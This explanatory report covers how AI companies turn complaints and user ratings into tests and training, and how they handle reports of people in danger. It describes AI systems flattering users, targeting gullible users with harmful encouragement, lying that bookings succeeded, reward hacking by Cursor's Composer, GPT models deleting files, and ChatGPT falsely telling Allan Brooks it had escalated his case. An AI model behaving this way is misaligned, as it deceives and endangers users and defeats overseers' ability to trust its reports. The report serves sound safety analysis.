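After a repair, the company can turn the complaint into a test to catch the fault if it returns in a later version. Engineers reduce the conversation to the shortest example that still goes wrong, remove anything personal and write down what counts as a failure. Then they run the test on both the faulty and the repaired versions. If the faulty version passes, the test hasn't captured the complaint. If only the repaired version passes, they add the test to the set that every new version must go through.

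For the complaint about medicines, a test might contain 20 versions of the question, with different drugs, tones and languages. An answer would fail if it approved of stopping the drug at once and gave no warning. Asking each version 15 times gives 300 answers, enough for a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects 1 in 100 answers. The company should keep some of the versions out of its training data, or the model may learn to answer the test questions properly but still give bad advice on similar ones.

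After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic developed evaluations that could better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and decided to run them continuously on the live service. A laboratory test could not have found requests going to the wrong servers. Anthropic now also checks for unexpected characters when it deploys new software. For Claude Code, it promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to gradually release any change that might make the model less capable.

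InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who criticized an "apparent absence of unit tests", the small tests that check one piece of code against a known right answer. Anthropic's published example for the third bug only printed the results for somebody to look at. Hearn had a point, because a small test can check by arithmetic whether a program has kept the most likely word, with far less work than checking a thousand conversations. But no unit test would have found the goblins, because every piece of code was doing what OpenAI had written it to do.

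Whether a test looks for the cause or the symptom also affects which faults it catches. Claude put Thai letters in English answers because of a wrong setting on its servers, and weeks later Codex switched to Korean because of an unrelated bug. A test for the wrong setting would have caught only the first fault, but a test for foreign characters could catch both. However, a test for one symptom can miss others, as a test that counted mentions of goblins would have missed mentions of raccoons.

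OpenAI does something similar when people report ways around its safeguards. In the safety documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it reproduces each reported jailbreak, adds a mitigation and tests again.

Tests and training for a known fault make it rarer but may not end it. OpenAI's documentation for an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, already had a section on avoiding data destruction, which warned that a simple request such as "clean the folder" can conceal a dangerous command. Before GPT-5.6 deleted anyone's home folder, OpenAI had also documented that the model might take destructive action instead of asking the user, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. The company responded to the July complaints by adding safeguards and advising users to choose safer settings. A later bug report about GPT-6 Sol, lasertiger's *Told to reboot a server, it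 destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, alleges more than $10,000 of damage. This is one user's account, but the report form included fields for the version, model and platform.

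## When user ratings train the model

Companies also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to train models. A rating can therefore change a model without anyone understanding the reason for it, whereas engineers have to understand a complaint before they can fix the fault behind it.

### From a thumbs-up to a reward

The usual method is reinforcement learning, which also gave ChatGPT its goblin habit. The model writes new answers, and training makes the kinds that score well more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the score, or reward, is a weighted mix of signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users.

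No user has seen these new answers, so the company needs software that predicts how people would rate them. Meta built a predictor for its assistant, Meta AI, whose users can put a heart on an answer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model was trained on a million conversations, 100,000 of them with hearts, to estimate the chance that an answer would get one. In normal use, people give hearts to only about 1 answer in 1,000.

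Suppose a user writes, "I feel great, so I'm stopping my heart medicine today." One answer warns that stopping suddenly is dangerous, and another congratulates the user. The congratulation gets a middling score for accuracy and safety because it is kind and states no false facts.

| | Warning | Congratulation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and safety | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Predicted chance of a thumbs-up | 0.3 | 0.8 |
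| Reward if ratings count for 20% | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Reward if ratings count for 50% | 0.55 | 0.65 |

The congratulation scores higher once ratings make up more than 37.5% of the reward. A company could exceed that share without deciding to care less about accuracy, because each signal it adds to the reward reduces the share of the others.

Training can turn a small advantage in reward into a large change in behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from a standard idealised model, in which an answer's probability after training is proportional to

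probability before training × e^(*β* × reward)

where *β* measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. If the model used to congratulate such users 20% of the time, the advantage of 0.1 in the last row raises that to 40% when *β* is 10 and to 83% when *β* is 30.

Shapira and his co-authors prove that training makes a model agree with false beliefs more often when agreeable answers are over-represented among those with high rewards. They trace this to the people who judge the answers. If those people favour agreement, the reward learned from their judgments will be higher for agreeable answers. The effect nearly vanishes on questions where the model is almost certain of its answer before this training.

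### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. The emails were one of the first signs of trouble at the company, though they looked like praise, and Altman asked staff to look into them. This account comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. If asked to rate ChatGPT, the people who sent the emails would presumably have given it a thumbs-up.

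OpenAI was then preparing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The update combined several changes, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, fresher data and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

OpenAI tried several candidate versions on a small share of users. The one it called HH did best, as users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day. HH also did well in most of OpenAI's automated tests. But the release process included no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

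Experienced staff also talk to each candidate before release, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check", and some of them felt that HH was slightly off. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI still released HH because the users who tried it had liked it.

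The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. Users immediately complained about the flattery. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. The model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which was more dangerous. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback for two days. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

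So user ratings helped create the fault, and OpenAI then released the model partly because users rated it well in a trial. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-ups will tend to do well in a trial that counts them, however else it has changed. Feedback after the launch helped expose the fault, but much of it came as written public complaints rather than ratings. One user may enjoy a compliment, but people who compare screenshots can see that ChatGPT is flattering everyone.

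It is less certain how much ratings were to blame. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's own teams concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI was more cautious in its published account, saying that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It reported no comparison with a model trained without the votes.

The restored version, from late March, was also too sycophantic, as Altman acknowledged in a post about "the last couple of" updates. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that OpenAI seemed to have used the votes in this way for the first time in April. If so, the votes can't explain the March version's sycophancy. But OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes votes as a routine part of shaping its models, so earlier versions may have learned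 from them too.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, consider letting volunteers try models early, and announce even subtle updates. Willison compared OpenAI's account to a good report on a service outage, though the fault here was in the model's personality.

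### Models that singled out susceptible users

A few months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on user approval could produce behavior much worse than flattery. They used language models to simulate users in four settings: therapy-like conversations, travel bookings, advice about risky choices such as trying smoking, and political questions. They mainly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. In each round, they collected conversations with especially good or bad ratings and trained the model on them, then used the new version in the next round.

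Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The model encouraged drug use and violence in users who wanted approval for them. When the booking tool failed, the model told users that their booking had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error and gave honest answers low ratings.

At first, every simulated user rewarded such answers. The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% did, and gave these users background details suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful plans while giving everyone else sensible advice. It did so even when the details did not mention gullibility, as long as something distinguished the two groups.

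A complaint channel would probably miss this fault, because in the experiment 98% of users had nothing to complain about and the other 2% liked the responses they got. Standard tests also missed it. With 2% of users susceptible, the model's scores for sycophancy and toxicity were the same as before training.

Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data. This barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's test scores, so the model looked safer than it was. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. That often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about bookings and instead talked users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

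These results show what effects training on approval can have, but not how often those effects occur in real products. The models were small, the researchers picked settings where they expected problems, and they concede that the advice setting was unrealistic.

A study of real people, *Power of Words* (2025), gives some support to the assumption that users reward manipulation. Participants talked to chatbots that used manipulative strategies to get private information out of them. They rated several of these chatbots about as highly as an ordinary one for trust and satisfaction, and rated one higher.

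A test at Anthropic suggests that careful training can remove much of the pull towards answers that users like but that could harm them. As described earlier, Claude's users gave more thumbs-ups than average to conversations that could mislead them or take decisions out of their hands. Sharma and colleagues checked whether a preference model, the software that scores answers during training, had the same bias. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers generated 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to bring out the problem, then used the preference model to choose among them. Giving it more answers to choose from made little difference to the share of harmful choices, so the model neither favoured such answers, as users seemed to, nor selected against them.

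### Training on live reactions

Meta has tested rewards based on real users' reactions. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a model, with reward weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety in each, but different weights for predicted heart reactions. They then tested each version on at least a million live prompts.

| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million answers | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
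| Answers containing "bye" per million | 7,200 | 20,000 | 28,000 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |

The third version earned 28% more hearts, but for every extra heart, about 74 more answers contained the word "bye". Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model had learned to say goodbye. It said goodbye to people who had typed gibberish, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version without the heart reward.

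Like the goblin habit, the goodbyes were harmless and easy to count. The predictor had other faults that could matter more. It was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes scored proper refusals too low because users rarely put a heart on them.

Another team at Meta decided against using such predictions as a direct reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team found that people rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but did reward the final answer, so the predictor scored long answers higher than useful questions. Thumbs-ups also clustered at the end of conversations, where flattery is common. The balance of positive and negative votes differed between topics, such as romantic role-play and requests for images, so the predictor could score the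 topic instead of the answer.

The team kept thumbs-up predictions as an additional score for choosing training examples. The main scoring model preferred the twelfth version's answers to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, even though users engaged with the twelfth version less deeply. The team now treats any preference rate above 65% as a warning that the model is exploiting the scoring model. This warning is useful, but the project's goal was engagement, so a model that made people unhealthily attached to it could still pass.

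### The case for using ratings

Despite these failures, keeping ratings out of training altogether would be wasteful. They cost almost nothing to collect, and OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The alternative is often to pay people to judge answers by the company's guidelines, but Han and colleagues argue that these people may not share ordinary users' priorities. Across ten earlier models, their predictor's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts after release, so a company could use the scores to tell in advance that users would like a model less.

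The best results come from programming, where users can check the work. Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that in a live trial Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) considers user feedback especially valuable for coding agents because it responds to what the agent did, though most developers still train on stored logs.

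Feedback can also help when most conversations contain none. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict users' scarce feedback and 24 features of an agent's behaviour visible in every log. When the model chose among eight attempts at a programming task, its choices succeeded 15.9 percentage points more often than random ones, counting only tasks where the choice affected the result.

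Composer still found ways to cheat. Cursor used to discard training examples that contained an invalid command, so Composer began to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it put off risky edits by asking questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with, because they notice when their work isn't getting done. Their argument is more plausible for code than for medical advice, and even with code, Cursor caught the question-asking by monitoring how often Composer made edits.

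### Remedies and what they cost

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This is appealing because a patient who enjoys the congratulations today may feel differently in hospital next week. But Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as whether a user keeps coming back, are much harder to predict from an answer.

Whether users come back is also a poor measure of benefit. HH did well on daily return, but in a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused this, because troubled people may use it more. A company could instead ask people weeks later whether they regretted following the model's advice. Such a survey would still miss those who went on believing something false,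 and it would be too slow for updating a model every five hours.

Sycophancy tests are quicker. In a simple one, a tester asks the model the same question twice, once as a user who states a wrong belief, and checks whether the answer changes. To catch the targeting that Williams and colleagues found, the test would also need to include users who seem lonely, ill or dependent on the chatbot.

A company gives up more when a model fails the test. OpenAI kept the sycophantic March version as its default because returning to an older one would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-5, released in August 2025, flattered users less, and outside experts found it safer, but some users called it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more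 daily users by the end of the year. A company under such pressure will be tempted to make the test easier to pass.

Shapira and colleagues propose lowering the reward when the model agrees with a false belief, by just enough that training doesn't make the model more sycophantic. This requires software that can identify false beliefs, or the model would learn to contradict users who are right. The penalty also doesn't remove any sycophancy the model had before this stage of training.

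A company can also avoid training the model on the complaints it investigates. If complaints lower the reward, the model can raise its score by stopping users from complaining without fixing the fault, as the booking assistant did when it lied. A fall in complaints would then no longer show that a repair had worked. Holding back some users' ratings from training as a check would not be enough, because those users probably like flattery too.

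Engineers could still train the model on what they learn from a complaint, once someone has worked out the right answer. Nie and colleagues did something similar when their chatbot kept answering Hindi speakers in English. They collected failures from live conversations, built training examples from them and corrected the scoring model's preference for English. On a difficult test set, the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%. This approach takes far more staff time than counting votes. OpenAI's published list of changes after the GPT-4o episode does not include such a separation.

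## Reports that a person is in danger

Some complaints describe a person who may soon be hurt. A company can't rely on the alarms and clusters described earlier to catch these, because several similar complaints must arrive before anyone looks, and there may only ever be one report about a particular woman's stalker or a particular man's delusions.

Delay also does more harm with these reports than with other complaints. If someone has a 3% chance of coming to harm each day without help, the chance is 19% over a week and 60% over 30 days, which is how long Anthropic took to repair its routing bug.

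Sometimes a team has only hours to act, and reviewing new clusters of complaints once a week would be too late. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes the death of Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with bipolar and schizoaffective disorders who came to believe that OpenAI had killed a conscious being inside its software. On 25 April 2025, Taylor told ChatGPT that he planned to "spill blood" and to provoke the police into shooting him. Its first replies seemed to encourage him, before its safety filters took effect and it urged him to seek help. The same day, Taylor reportedly charged at police officers with a knife, and they shot him dead.

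People who read these reports need clinical or safety training, because the most important sentence may look like a side issue. Suppose a customer complains about hitting a message limit and adds that they haven't slept for four days because they are close to a discovery. An ordinary support agent would explain the limit, while someone trained to recognise mania would see the lack of sleep as the urgent part, though nobody can diagnose mania from an email.

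### The emails of March 2025

OpenAI had an early chance to notice people in this state in March 2025, when users sent Sam Altman and other leaders rapturous emails about ChatGPT. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the emails alerted the company to "this new behaviour we hadn't seen before".

Kwon described the emails as evidence about the model, and they were good evidence, but some of the people who wrote them may have needed help that week. OpenAI was poorly prepared to find others like them because its investigations team looked for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

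The model changed slowly. In June, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, gave an internal talk about protecting vulnerable users, and some employees responded with stories about their own relatives and friends. GPT-5, which pushed back against delusional thinking, became the default in August, five months after the emails.

By November, the Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Nobody knows how many of these crises a faster response would have prevented. OpenAI could not have judged how widespread the problem was from a few strange emails, but they were a reason to search for more cases, since few people in trouble would have thought of writing to the chief executive.

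### Allan Brooks tries to report ChatGPT

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto with no history of mental illness, used to ask ChatGPT everyday questions, such as whether his dog would die from eating shepherd's pie. In May 2025 he asked it about pi, according to Michigan Public (2026), and the conversation moved on to the nature of mathematics and reality. ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a formula that endangered the world's technological infrastructure, and advised him to warn national security agencies.

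The episode lasted about three weeks, and Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT ran to 300 hours and more than a million words. If those figures cover the same period, he was talking to ChatGPT for about 14 hours a day. Wilkins recounts in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* that he went without food and sleep to continue. He broke free with the help of another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

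Brooks then tried to report what had happened so that OpenAI could protect other users. He first told ChatGPT, which replied that it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". When he asked for proof, it said that the conversation had triggered a critical moderation flag, that ChatGPT had manually triggered another, and that the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident".

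ChatGPT had done none of this. It can't request a human review, and it has no access to the system that flags conversations for OpenAI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who had spent four years at the company, studied the whole transcript. He knew about these limits, but found ChatGPT so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether they had changed. OpenAI confirmed that they had not. This makes the Brooks case stronger evidence than the similar FTC complaint from a user in Pennsylvania, which nobody has verified.

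Brooks also wrote repeatedly to OpenAI's support team, describing the psychological harm in detail and including excerpts from the conversation. He said that ChatGPT "had a severe psychological impact on me", but according to Futurism the replies became increasingly generic, and one explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. Adler found that support offered advice on personalisation settings and did not pass the case to the Trust and Safety team, which handles abuse and dangerous use.

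By then Brooks had recognised the delusion, so he was probably in less danger than he had been in May. But after his report, a trained person should still have checked how he was, and engineers should have received the excerpts, since other users were talking to the same model.

Adler first proposes that if ChatGPT can't alert anyone, it should say so and direct the user to a channel that works. False claims to have reported a conversation should be among the easier faults to test for, because the right answer to "Have you reported this to OpenAI?" is known in advance. OpenAI could instead give ChatGPT a way to send conversations to staff with the user's consent, but it would then need enough staff to read them.

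Adler also wants companies to staff their support teams with people trained to handle reports like Brooks's, and to make better use of the safety tools they already have. He told Fortune that OpenAI had classifiers capable of detecting that ChatGPT was "over-validating" Brooks, but that their results weren't connected to the rest of the company's safety work. This is a serious criticism, although the classifiers' success on one extreme transcript doesn't show how many harmless conversations they would flag. A simpler first check would be to look for people who use ChatGPT for 14 hours a day.

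His last proposal is that the chatbot gently encourage users to end very long conversations and start new ones. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long chats. A new chat might interrupt a delusion, but it could also make evidence harder to find if the user later wanted to complain.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI told Fortune that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress, with advice from mental health experts. According to Psychiatric Times (2025), the company had admitted in August 2025 that ChatGPT could be too agreeable and had promised better crisis detection.

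That October, OpenAI released an update meant to help the model recognise distress and calm the conversation. The same year, ChatGPT began to suggest breaks during long sessions, and OpenAI started searching conversations for discussions of suicide and self-harm. Parents can now receive an alert if their child indicates a plan to harm themselves. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026.

Psychiatrists at Stanford and the group Common Sense Media compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in October 2025. They found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice, but could not pick up harmful patterns over many exchanges. That weakness matters a great deal in cases like Brooks's, where no single message may look alarming. OpenAI says it has made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

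Improving a chatbot's replies doesn't by itself bring in a person who can help. Moore, a researcher interviewed by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), said that chatbots have no way to "route an unstable person toward help". OpenAI's alerts to parents partly address this, but only for children.

The alerts also send information only from OpenAI to the family. None of these changes gives a friend, sibling or former partner a faster way to warn the company about an adult, which is the kind of warning at issue in a lawsuit filed in 2026.

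### Doe v. OpenAI

The following account gives only the plaintiff's side. It comes from the *Complaint* (2026) that the lawyer Ali Moghaddas filed in San Francisco on 9 April 2026 for a woman suing as Jane Doe. She had not seen her ex-boyfriend's conversations with ChatGPT, so she relied on documents he had made with it and on his emails to OpenAI, which he had blind-copied to her.

Doe alleges that months of heavy use of GPT-4o convinced the man, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, that he had found a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were watching him. In July 2025 she urged him to see a mental health professional. He replied that ChatGPT scored him as a "level 10 in sanity". He also used it to write dozens of imitation psychological reports about her and sent them to her family, friends and colleagues. One report scored his integrity at 96% and hers at 26%.

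According to Doe, on 28 August an automated system flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and OpenAI deactivated it. He appealed, and later that day the company wrote that it had carefully reviewed the account, was upholding its decision and would consider no further appeals. The next day it told him the deactivation had been incorrect, apologised for the inconvenience and restored his access.

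His paid subscription had not come back, so he wrote to the Trust and Safety team to demand an explanation and compensation. A second email linked to one of the reports about Doe, which gave her full name. On 31 August the team told him to check that he had logged in to the right account and to send a screen recording if the problem continued. He answered that this was "a matter of life or death" and that he was writing 215 scientific papers, so fast that he had no time to read them. Doe alleges that OpenAI restored his subscription and took no steps to protect anyone.

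On 13 November Doe wrote to OpenAI's Trust and Safety and general support addresses. She named the man, gave his email address, said he was stalking her, and explained how ChatGPT was helping him produce the reports and feeding his delusions. She asked for a permanent ban and offered more documents. Few reports from outsiders will give a company so much it can check. The next day general support called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and said OpenAI was carefully reviewing it. Doe says she never heard from the company again.

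Two days after her warning, the man left her a voicemail accusing her of harming young people. His messages grew more threatening, and on 31 December he told her in a voicemail that she might not walk away with her legs intact. The same day he had ChatGPT encode a message saying that she had disappeared and that he had no evidence she was alive, and he sent it to her and her family. Police arrested him in January 2026, and he faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

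If Doe's account is right, OpenAI repeatedly made decisions without using information it already had.

| Decision | Information that mattered | Where OpenAI had it, according to Doe |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring the account on 29 August | He was fixated on real people, including Doe | His conversations |
| Treating his emails as a login problem on 31 August | OpenAI had flagged him three days earlier, and he had linked to a report about a named woman | His account history and the emails themselves |
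| Leaving the account open after Doe's warning in November | The flag, his August emails and the report with her name | His account history and Trust and Safety's mailbox |
| Encoding the message on 31 December | The woman it named had reported him as a stalker | The two mailboxes she had written to |

The decision on 29 August is the hardest to judge. Doe argues that the user's later arrest proves the deactivation was right, but bomb threats in January don't show that he was asking about weapons in August. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what triggered the flag. A reviewer may have correctly decided that the user wasn't planning a mass killing, but missed that he was ill and fixated on Doe because the appeal was only about weapons.

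The complaint says that the account contained conversations called "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation" when a reviewer restored it. The evidence for those titles is a screenshot that the man sent Doe around 25 September, nearly four weeks after the account was restored, so the conversations may not have existed in August. They would have existed by the time Doe warned OpenAI in November, unless the man had deleted them.

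Even then, a conversation title can mislead. In *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), Eugene Volokh guesses that the "suffocation" title refers to the man's theory that mothers' sleep apnea deprives unborn babies of oxygen. The man's list of papers includes "Fetal Asphyxiation from Maternal Sleep Apnea", which supports that reading. A reader would have had to open the conversations to tell a medical delusion from a plan to kill.

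A shared history of each account would have made the November decision easier. Suppose a stalking accusation alone means a 20% chance that the accused user is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 4. If disordered emails to the company are five times as common among dangerous users as among others, they raise the odds to 5 to 4, or 56%. If a safety flag is three times as common among dangerous users, it raises the odds to 15 to 4, or 79%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the signs as independent. A flag that staff have overturned should count for less, but in this example the accusation and emails make danger more likely than not even without the flag.

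### OpenAI's response and the court order

OpenAI told the Daily Journal by email that it was reviewing the filing and had suspended relevant accounts. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI dated the suspension to 8 April, "when it was first informed of the situation". That is hard to reconcile with Doe's November email and the reply she quotes, unless OpenAI meant that it had only just learned of the man's impending release. A criminal court had ordered his release on 8 April because the state had failed to move him to a mental health facility in time.

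Doe wanted more than a suspension because OpenAI had reversed its previous ban within a day. In her request for an emergency order, *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), she asked the court to keep the man off all OpenAI products and to make the company ensure he had not opened new accounts. On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on 6 May, when the court would consider a longer order. He also told OpenAI to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs by 17 April.

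The order did not decide whether Doe's allegations are true. The logs could settle some factual questions, such as what a reviewer would have seen in August and November, but would be less help in showing what the man would have done without ChatGPT. Robert Tauler, a lawyer not involved in the case, told the Daily Journal that he found the causation "very attenuated".

Doe also has to show that OpenAI owed her a duty. She argues that the company helped put her in danger by restoring the man's account and then ignoring her warning, according to an earlier post in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that in a separate suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. It would be harder for OpenAI to argue that it could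 not have known of the danger to Doe, who says she told the company herself.

Besides damages, Doe wants OpenAI to promptly escalate credible reports of stalking and threats, keep a record of earlier safety flags, and let staff reverse a flag only after a documented review. That last measure would take little effort and would also protect innocent users, because the next reviewer could see why a colleague had cleared them.

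### False accusations, privacy and the number of urgent reports

A company can't ban everyone who is reported as dangerous, because a stalker could use the same email address to accuse a victim and get the victim's account cut off. In the Doe case, OpenAI allegedly received accusations from both sides, first a report from the man portraying Doe as the abuser and then Doe's own.

OpenAI could have acted in this case without deciding who had mistreated whom. Its rules prohibited harassment and profiling people by their social behaviour or personal traits. Staff could check whether the account had produced scored psychological reports about a named woman, and the man had sent them a link to one. Many warnings are harder to check. For example, a sister who says her brother has stopped taking his medication may be right even if his conversations look normal.

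How sure staff need to be should depend on what they are about to do. It is worth acting when the probability that the danger is real exceeds

harm from a false alarm ÷ (harm from a false alarm + harm prevented if the danger is real)

Suppose that wrongly suspending an account for a day does 1 point of harm, wrongly sending the police to someone's home does 25, and either step would prevent 100 points of harm in a real case. Suspension is then worthwhile if the probability that the case is real is above about 1%, and calling the police is worthwhile above 20%. If suspension would prevent only a tenth of the harm, because the person would carry on without ChatGPT, the threshold for suspension rises to 9%.

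Police visits deserve a high score for possible harm. Alex Taylor's father had called the police in the hope that they would take his son for a psychiatric evaluation. Suspending an account is safer, but it may enrage somebody who depends on the chatbot, and it removes a source of help if the chatbot has been giving good advice. Restoring an account can also do harm. Doe alleges that OpenAI's apology convinced the man that he and ChatGPT were right and everyone else was wrong. A neutral message that his access was back would have been better.

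The person accused may also have nobody to defend their interests. Volokh pointed out that the man in the Doe case was not a party to the proceedings and could not argue for his own freedom of speech. OpenAI similarly argued that barring someone from ChatGPT for every purpose goes too far. These concerns apply to court orders, because a private company can close an account without violating the constitutional right to free speech. They are still a good reason for the company to tell a suspended user how to appeal.

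Reading conversations to protect people can conflict with users' privacy. Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. OpenAI also faces a lawsuit alleging that it failed to act on conversations it could have read. Staff have a much stronger justification for opening conversations when they have a specific warning about one account than when they are searching generally. They could limit the intrusion by starting with the dates and names in the warning, and by recording who read what.

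The company should also avoid telling the reported user who complained. If a stalker learns that his victim has reported him, she may be in more danger. The company can't tell the victim everything, because the stalker's account is private. But it could tell her that a trained person has read her report, give her a case number and explain how to report new threats to the same person.

Volume makes searching conversations for people in danger harder than reading warnings about them. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* notes that OpenAI's estimates imply 0.15% of users express suicidal intent in a given week. With 800 million users, that is 1.2 million people. If a trained reader spent ten minutes on each, the work would take 200,000 hours a week, or 5,000 full-time staff. So software has to make most of the first decisions, and it will make some mistakes that no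 person sees.

Far fewer people will write to the company about someone they know. If outsiders reported 1 in 1,000 of those users, the company would receive 1,200 warnings a week. At half an hour each, 15 full-time staff could read them. Even if nine mistaken or malicious warnings arrived for every real one, the company would need 150 staff, which a company with hundreds of millions of users could afford.

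Staff won't always be able to tell from how urgent a message looks whether the warning is real. But they would at least be reading messages from people who know the user and may have seen things the user would never tell a chatbot.

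## Legal deadlines, appeals and reporting routes outside the company

A company that ignores a report of harm usually breaks its own promises but no law. A law can add what the company's own channel lacks, such as a deadline, a duty to explain decisions, an appeal, a second recipient outside the company, or published figures. Jane Doe says she heard nothing more after OpenAI called her warning extremely serious. If the law had required OpenAI to tell her the outcome by a certain date, she would at least have known whether to look for help elsewhere.

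European and US laws provide some deadlines, appeals and outside reporting routes, but mostly for public posts, intimate images and catastrophes. They do much less for someone who complains that a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice.

### Two ways to report the same nude image

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, tested whether the social network X responds better to reports backed by law. They used AI to create nude images of five fictional women, and checked with facial recognition and image searches that the women resembled no real person. They then posted each image ten times, using ten new accounts.

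The researchers posed as the women and reported half of the posts under X's policy against non-consensual nudity. They reported the other half as copyright infringement under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American law that exposes platforms to lawsuits if they don't promptly remove infringing material.

| | Reported as copyright infringement | Reported as non-consensual nudity |
|---|---|---|
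| Images reported | 25 | 25 |
| Images removed within 21 days | 25 | 0 |
| Time to removal | 13 to 25 hours, 20 on average | none removed |
| Accounts that posted the images | X temporarily suspended all five | X took no action against any of the five |

X removed all the copies of one woman's image within minutes of each other, so the 50 reports probably led to far fewer than 50 separate decisions. The copyright form also asked for a street address, a link to the original image and a legal declaration, while the nudity form asked for official identification, so the audit compares two whole procedures, not just a law with a policy. But a result of 25 to 0 is unlikely to be due to chance, and X was clearly able to remove a nude image within about a day.

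The copyright results also suggest that legal channels may lead platforms to act on doubtful claims. American copyright law protects only works with a human author, so probably no one owned the copyright in these images. X accepted all 25 claims and punished the accounts, though it may not have known that the images came from an AI model.

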